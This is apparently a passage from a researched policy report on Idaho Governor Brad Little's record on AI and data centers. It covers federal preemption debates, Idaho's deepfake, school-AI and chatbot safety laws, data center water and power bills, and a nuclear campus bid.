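The governors left room for a federal standard. They called their examples changes that "every state, and Congress, should get behind", and they complained in part that the federal rules didn't exist yet. A governor could have signed that and later supported a national law that replaced state protections with equally strong ones. The governors also wrote that they could not support "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Taken alone, that would rule out most preemption, but they were writing about one provision, which had no federal standard attached. The safer reading is that they opposed preemption without a federal standard and took no position on preemption that came with one.

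A politician can hold both positions, as Blackburn has. In May 2025 she said Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed "something that is federally preemptive". In March 2026 she released a draft bill that would override conflicting state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

### Idaho and Trump's order

In November 2025 members of Congress considered adding a ban on state AI laws to a military spending bill. Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, who had once run against Little in a primary, joined 35 other attorneys general from both parties in opposing it. Labrador went further than the governors had, saying he would "never support" federal limits on how a state protects its citizens as long as the state keeps within the Constitution, according to the Idaho Attorney General's Office. His office also cited Idaho's criminal law on AI-generated child sexual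 abuse material, while the governors' letter had given no Idaho example. In their joint letter, which was milder than Labrador's statement, the attorneys general offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort", The Spokesman-Review reported. The House passed the military bill on December 10 without a ban.

The next day Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered too burdensome. A president cannot preempt state law without Congress, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025), so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state requirements, according to The Regulatory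 Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026).

States with onerous AI laws would lose their "non-deployment" funds, the part of the federal rural broadband money not needed for building networks (Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025)). Jessica Gunder, a law professor at the University of Idaho, said the administration was "holding this rural broadband funding hostage". She expected states to sue, and thought the courts would consider whether rural broadband was closely enough related to AI to justify the condition.

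Representative Jeff Ehlers, a Meridian Republican who co-chaired the legislature's interim committee on AI, thought Trump's order posed little threat to Idaho. In East Idaho News' *Trump signed an order blocking 'onerous' AI laws*, he said the order's call for a "minimally burdensome" approach matched Idaho's own. He thought it was aimed at states like Colorado, which had passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms. Idaho's 2024 laws dealt with sexual images of children and political deepfakes, and he believed they fitted the order's exception for protecting children, though the exception more clearly fits the first subject than the second. Ehlers accepted that states would resist if Washington tried to take back broadband money, but he was hopeful that "they won't come after Idaho".

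Around the time of the order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was pressing ahead with his own AI proposals. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, who had signed the governors' letter, called for an alternative that would protect children. Little has made no known public statement on the order or on any later preemption proposal. He has since appeared with Trump at the White House to promote a pledge on data centers' electricity costs (Office of the Governor of Idaho's *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House*), which is a separate issue from preemption.

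### Where preemption stands

Ehlers was right about Colorado. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed that day to pause enforcement, and legislators later replaced the law with a narrower one. Otherwise the order has had less effect than its wording suggested. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but by late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, which was due on March 11, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. The White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state, and legislatures had introduced more AI bills than the year before (Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). Idaho was among the states that passed new laws on chatbots.

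The administration has also used informal pressure. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's bill on the most advanced AI models died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Fiefia then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In Congress, supporters of preemption have moved toward a narrower measure than the 2025 moratorium. In January 2026 a coalition of organizations asked for temporary preemption of certain state laws while Congress develops a lasting framework (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that paired federal rules with three years of preemption (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework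 that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would have blocked only state rules on how companies develop models and left states free to regulate how people offer and use them, so Idaho's laws on deepfakes and chatbots would probably have survived. The draft still drew heavy criticism, including from a coalition of state lawmakers (StateScoop, *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*).

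Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC, which has fought every federal attempt since December 2025, says no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democratic win but thinks the win could lead to a federal standard.

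## How has he used state power over AI and data centers?

Little has used state power over AI and data centers mostly by signing bills that legislators wrote. Between March 2024 and April 2026 he signed three laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), one on AI in schools, one on chatbots, and two on the water and electricity that data centers use. His own main initiative is a bid for a federal nuclear campus, which the state expected data centers to follow. His few public comments on AI are mostly about schools and electricity.

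### The deepfake laws of 2024

An Idaho law in force since July 2022 denies legal personhood to AI, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation. Two years later, the legislature turned to how people use AI.

On March 19, 2024, Little signed House Bill 575, which makes it a crime to share a realistic fake sexual image of an identifiable person. The law applies when the person did not consent and the image would cause substantial distress, or when the sharer means to harass or humiliate, according to AGORA's *Idaho HB 575 (Disclosing Explicit Synthetic Media)* (2024). It also covers people who demand money by threatening to release such an image. A first offense is a misdemeanor, and a second within five years is a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $25,000, or both.

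House Bill 465 extended the law on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. It passed with no votes against it, and Little signed it on March 25, according to Idaho Legislature records. Representative Dori Healey, a sponsor, told a House committee that people had used the technology to make hundreds of new images of children who had already been abused. Jared Mendenhall, an Idaho Falls detective, said investigators could still spot a fake on close inspection but had "a very short amount of time" before they couldn't (East Idaho News' *Gov. Little signs AI-generated porn bill into law*).

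The same day, Little signed House Bill 664, the Freedom From AI-Rigged Elections Act. A candidate misrepresented by fake audio or video in a campaign message can ask a court to stop the message and can sue its maker for damages. The maker has a defense if the message carries a prominent statement that it "has been manipulated". The candidate has to prove the fakery by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require (AGORA's *Idaho HB 664 (Freedom From AI-Rigged Elections Act)* (2024)). Idaho was the tenth state with such a law, according to Public Citizen's *Idaho Becomes 10th State to Regulate AI Deepfakes in Elections* (2024). The bill's sponsor, Representative Ilana Rubel, argued that voters "must be able to believe their eyes and ears".

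Little is not known to have proposed any of the three or to have explained why he signed them.

### AI in schools

Little held a public signing at the Statehouse on March 26, 2026, for Senate Bill 1227, on generative AI in public schools, though the Idaho Legislature dates his formal signature to March 19. The final votes were 62 to 6 in the House and 27 to 6 in the Senate.

The law, in force since July 1, 2026, directs the state Department of Education to write a statewide framework for generative AI in education. Every school district and charter school must then adopt a policy that fits the framework, defines appropriate and prohibited uses, and protects students' privacy (Idaho Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026)). Companies that sell software to schools must disclose whether it uses generative AI. The framework must also ensure that no generative AI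 "replaces or eliminates a human teacher", according to PolicyRisk's *Generative artificial intelligence in education framework*. Legislators added that requirement after the bill was introduced (Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1227* (2026)).

Senator Kevin Cook, an Idaho Falls Republican and software engineer, sponsored the law after spending the previous summer working on the subject with educators and parents. He left it open-ended so that it could adapt. Debbie Critchfield, the state superintendent, said she had once asked a class of fourth graders how many used AI every day, and every child raised a hand.

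The state had no money that year to train teachers, so it turned to outside partners, KIVI-TV reported. Microsoft, the chipmaker Micron, the courseware company Stukent and the Idaho National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research site, are providing free training or materials. State education leaders expect to train 40,000 educators and students by 2029. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in what teachers learn about them.

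At the signing, Little compared the moment to the years when "we were telling every kid they needed to learn coding". He cited Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. People had expected that not to happen, he said, "and it just continued to happen", and AI was moving even faster. He also said that "the AI genie is out of the bottle" and nobody would put it back (Lincoln, 2026, *'The genie's out of the bottle'*). He called the bill "a great place to start".

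These are his fullest known remarks on AI itself. They focus on adapting to it and do not dwell on what it might do to Idaho's children. He wanted those children to be able to thrive and stay in the state. At his 2019 inauguration, he had made that the test for every decision.

The State Board of Education approved the framework on August 12, 2026. It still needs the legislature's approval in 2027, and would then take effect before the 2027–28 school year, according to Idaho EdNews' *State Board roundup* (2026). Critchfield said nothing in the law "compels anyone to utilize AI" and that many people had misread it as an order to use AI in class.

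### The chatbot law

On March 31, 2026, Little signed Senate Bill 1297, the Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulates AI companies directly. He did so less than four months after Trump's order against burdensome state AI laws. The bill had passed the Senate 21 to 12 and the House 54 to 12 (Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026)). It takes effect on July 1, 2027. Several trackers of state laws give the wrong effective date, though Orrick gives the right one.

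The act covers a "conversational AI service", a publicly available program that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, image or sound. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026) then exempts nine kinds of program:

- tools designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers
- features inside other software that is not itself a conversational AI service
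- video game chatbots that talk only about the game and avoid mental health, self-harm and material harmful to minors
- programs designed for one narrow topic
- products designed and marketed mainly for businesses
- voice assistants for consumer devices
- programs a business uses only internally
- services open only to people with a commercial agreement with the operator
- chatbots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, technical help or certain kinds of research and analysis

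The operator, meaning the person or company that offers the chatbot to the public, must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis service. The operator may not knowingly program the chatbot to claim that it is designed to provide professional mental health care.

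The act sets stricter rules for operators who know, or are reasonably certain, that an account holder is under 18. These rules apply, for example, to a companion app where a 15-year-old has entered her real birth date and talks to a character who plays her boyfriend. The operator must either keep a visible notice on the screen that she is talking to AI, or tell her at the start of each session and at least every three hours. It may not award points at unpredictable intervals to keep her using the app. It must take reasonable measures to stop the character from claiming to be human, simulating emotional dependence on her, making romantic innuendos or producing sexual content. It must also offer her parents account tools where the risks call for them.

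If she then asks her phone company's chatbot about a bill, the act doesn't apply, because that chatbot is used only for customer service. The act wouldn't require the phone company to have a suicide protocol even if she told the chatbot that she wanted to die. A game company's chatbot, however, loses its exemption if it discusses self-harm.

The law probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, if a court agrees that they mainly simulate conversation. People use them for work, but the productivity exemption is for chatbots used "only" for such purposes.

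The penalty is $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or the actual damages if those are greater. A court can also order the operator to stop. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, so a family whose child was harmed could not sue under the act. Raúl Labrador will be the first attorney general to decide how strictly to enforce it. A company that develops an AI model is not liable when another company's chatbot, built on that model, breaks the rules.

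The bill's sponsors, Senator Ben Toews and Representative Jaron Crane, wanted safety standards for programs that imitate people, limits on features that encourage excessive use, and tools for parents. They said the bill would cost the state nothing (Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose RS33347 / S1297* (2026)). A Google representative testified in favor, saying it would set consistent standards across the industry, according to KIVI-TV's *Idaho Senate committee advances AI safety bill aimed at protecting minors online*.

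The Idaho Freedom Foundation, whose president had criticized Little's tax votes in 2018, opposed the bill. Miller (2026), in *Senate Bill 1297*, scored it minus two for the foundation, taking off one point for new market regulation and one for the penalties. His most useful criticism is that the bill doesn't specify how an operator should find out a user's age. An operator who never asks may never be "reasonably certain" that a user is a minor, and the rules for minors then wouldn't apply. The obvious remedy, making everyone prove their age, would be heavier regulation than the bill the foundation opposed.

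Little signed the act the day after it reached him. He has made no known public comment on it.

### Water, electricity and taxes

Idaho first tried to attract data centers. In 2020, during Little's first term, the legislature exempted them from sales tax if they invested enough and created enough jobs. The exemption drew Meta, Facebook's parent company, to Kuna, near Boise (Finney, 2023). The Idaho Conservation League's *The Data Center Boom and Idaho's Resource Future* reports that Meta's building is 960,000 square feet and could use up to 200 megawatts of power.

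By 2026 legislators were more worried about what such buildings would use. They took up three bills, and two reached Little:

| Bill | Subject | House vote | Senate vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Bill 895 | Cooling water | 58–10 | 32–1 | Little signed it April 2 |
| House Bill 911 | Large new electricity loads | 65–3 | 34–1 | Little signed it April 10 |
| House Bill 897 | Tax exemptions | 68–0 | 34–0, as amended | Never reached Little |

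Under House Bill 895, data centers that begin construction on or after July 1, 2026 may not use up water for cooling unless a city, a water district or a water and sewer district supplies it (Idaho Legislature's *Limitations on consumptive use* (2026)). Representative Britt Raybould, who sponsored the bill with House Speaker Mike Moyle, told senators that a large data center cooled by evaporation can consume up to 100 million gallons a year, while a closed-loop system, which recirculates its water, needs about 100,000 (Idaho Legislature's *Minutes Senate Resources & Environment Committee* (2026)).

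But the law doesn't require closed loops. A data center can still evaporate as much water as a city will sell it, and the Conservation League, which supported the bill, wants the legislature to go further. Meta's building is exempt because construction began earlier. The league estimates that the building could use 400,000 to 600,000 gallons a day, which over a full year would exceed even Raybould's figure for evaporative cooling. Kuna's mayor, Joe Stear, however, said Meta had spent about an extra year redesigning the building to rely more on fans and less on water (KIVI-TV's *Treat our water with care*). It isn't clear whether the league's estimate accounts for the redesign.

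House Bill 911 protects the households and businesses that already buy power from a utility. It covers any customer, data center or not, that adds 50 megawatts or more of demand within five years under a contract signed from July 2026 on. The state Public Utilities Commission must approve the contract before the utility can serve such a customer. The utility must show that service to everyone else will not get worse and that the large customer will pay its full cost, including its share of any power plants and lines that the utility would not otherwise need (Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 911* (2026)). The large customer must also put up financial security, because other customers could otherwise end up paying for a power plant built to serve a data center that closed early. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting its demand among several connections.

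House Bill 897 would have cut back the 2020 tax break. Future data centers would have lost the exemption on construction materials, kept it on equipment for only 20 years, and paid electricity rates that recovered the full cost of serving them (Idaho Legislature's *Minutes Senate Local Government & Taxation Committee* (2026)). Nobody in either chamber voted against it. The Senate amended the bill and returned it on April 2 to the House, which sent it to a committee and took no further recorded action (Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 897* (2026)). The House seems to have run out of time. The bill never reached Little, and the 2020 exemption stands.

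### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On July 23, 2026, Little joined Trump and other governors at the White House to support an expanded Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Participants in the voluntary pledge promise that existing customers will not pay for the power new data centers need. Technology companies were the first to take it, and the expanded version added utilities, data center developers and governors.

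The Office of the Governor of Idaho listed three priorities for Little: large new users of electricity should pay for the generation and transmission they require, communities should have "a meaningful voice" when someone proposes a large data center, and the country should produce more energy of every kind, especially power that operators can turn on when needed.

Idaho law already required the first of these, since House Bill 911 had taken effect three weeks earlier and, unlike the pledge, is binding. The second has less legal support. House Bill 895 gives communities some leverage, because a data center that wants to evaporate water now needs a local supplier willing to provide it, but neither law gives residents a vote on whether a data center is built. Local officials can already refuse one. The Conservation League reported that a proposed data center in Pocatello was rejected over water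 and other concerns, and that the developer was appealing.

In a written statement, Little presented AI mainly as a reason to produce more power. He said the United States was competing with other countries to lead in AI and advanced manufacturing, and would need "abundant, affordable energy" to win.

### The nuclear campus

Little's own plan for producing power relies heavily on nuclear energy. In September 2025 he set up an Advanced Nuclear Energy Task Force by executive order. On March 31, 2026 he announced that Idaho had applied to host a Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus, one of several sites where the US Department of Energy wants to modernize the whole nuclear fuel cycle. "I support the growth of Idaho's nuclear industry," he said in *Idaho aims to anchor new nuclear innovation campus in Idaho* (Office of the Governor of Idaho, 2026). Cally Younger, who runs his energy office, said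 Little wanted private companies to do much of the building at the Idaho National Laboratory.

In return, Idaho would have to accept and store spent nuclear fuel and high-level radioactive waste, Corbin reports in *Nuclear campus deal would require Idaho to accept fuel waste*. The laboratory sits on porous rock above the Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer, which Little has spent years trying to restore, and critics feared a "waste dump" (East Idaho News' *Little pitches Idaho to lead America's nuclear future*).

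The campus would also need water. In *Water is a missing element in the grand plan*, Jones (2026) objected that the state had promised to find "industrial-scale" supplies on the site without identifying any. Jim Jones had signed the 1990 agreement that fixed the laboratory's water rights when he was Idaho's attorney general. He argued that any increase would require a new right at the expense of farmers and other existing users.

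Jones was also alarmed that the application mentioned data centers. The application is more reassuring about them than he allowed, because it anticipated cooling methods that use no water, and Raybould's figures suggest how much those could save. Cooling reactors and reprocessing fuel may be the harder problem. Jones also worried that data centers on federal land might escape state and local control, in which case the water and electricity laws that Little had just signed might not protect anyone from them. He wanted the Energy Department to promise in writing that it would not use national security to get around state law.

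Three of Little's election opponents raised concerns about the nuclear innovation campus in August (News From The States' *Little's challengers in Idaho gubernatorial race express concern over nuclear innovation campus* (2026)). In September, Little called protecting the Snake aquifer "non-negotiable" in talks about the campus (News From The States' *In nuclear campus talks, Idaho Gov. Brad Little says protecting Snake aquifer* (2026)).

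In July, the Department of Energy named Idaho, Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana as contenders for nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses (*Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). In early December, it chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting agreements (Patel, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*, 2026). Mullenix (2026) reports in *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus* that Idaho is still negotiating with the department.
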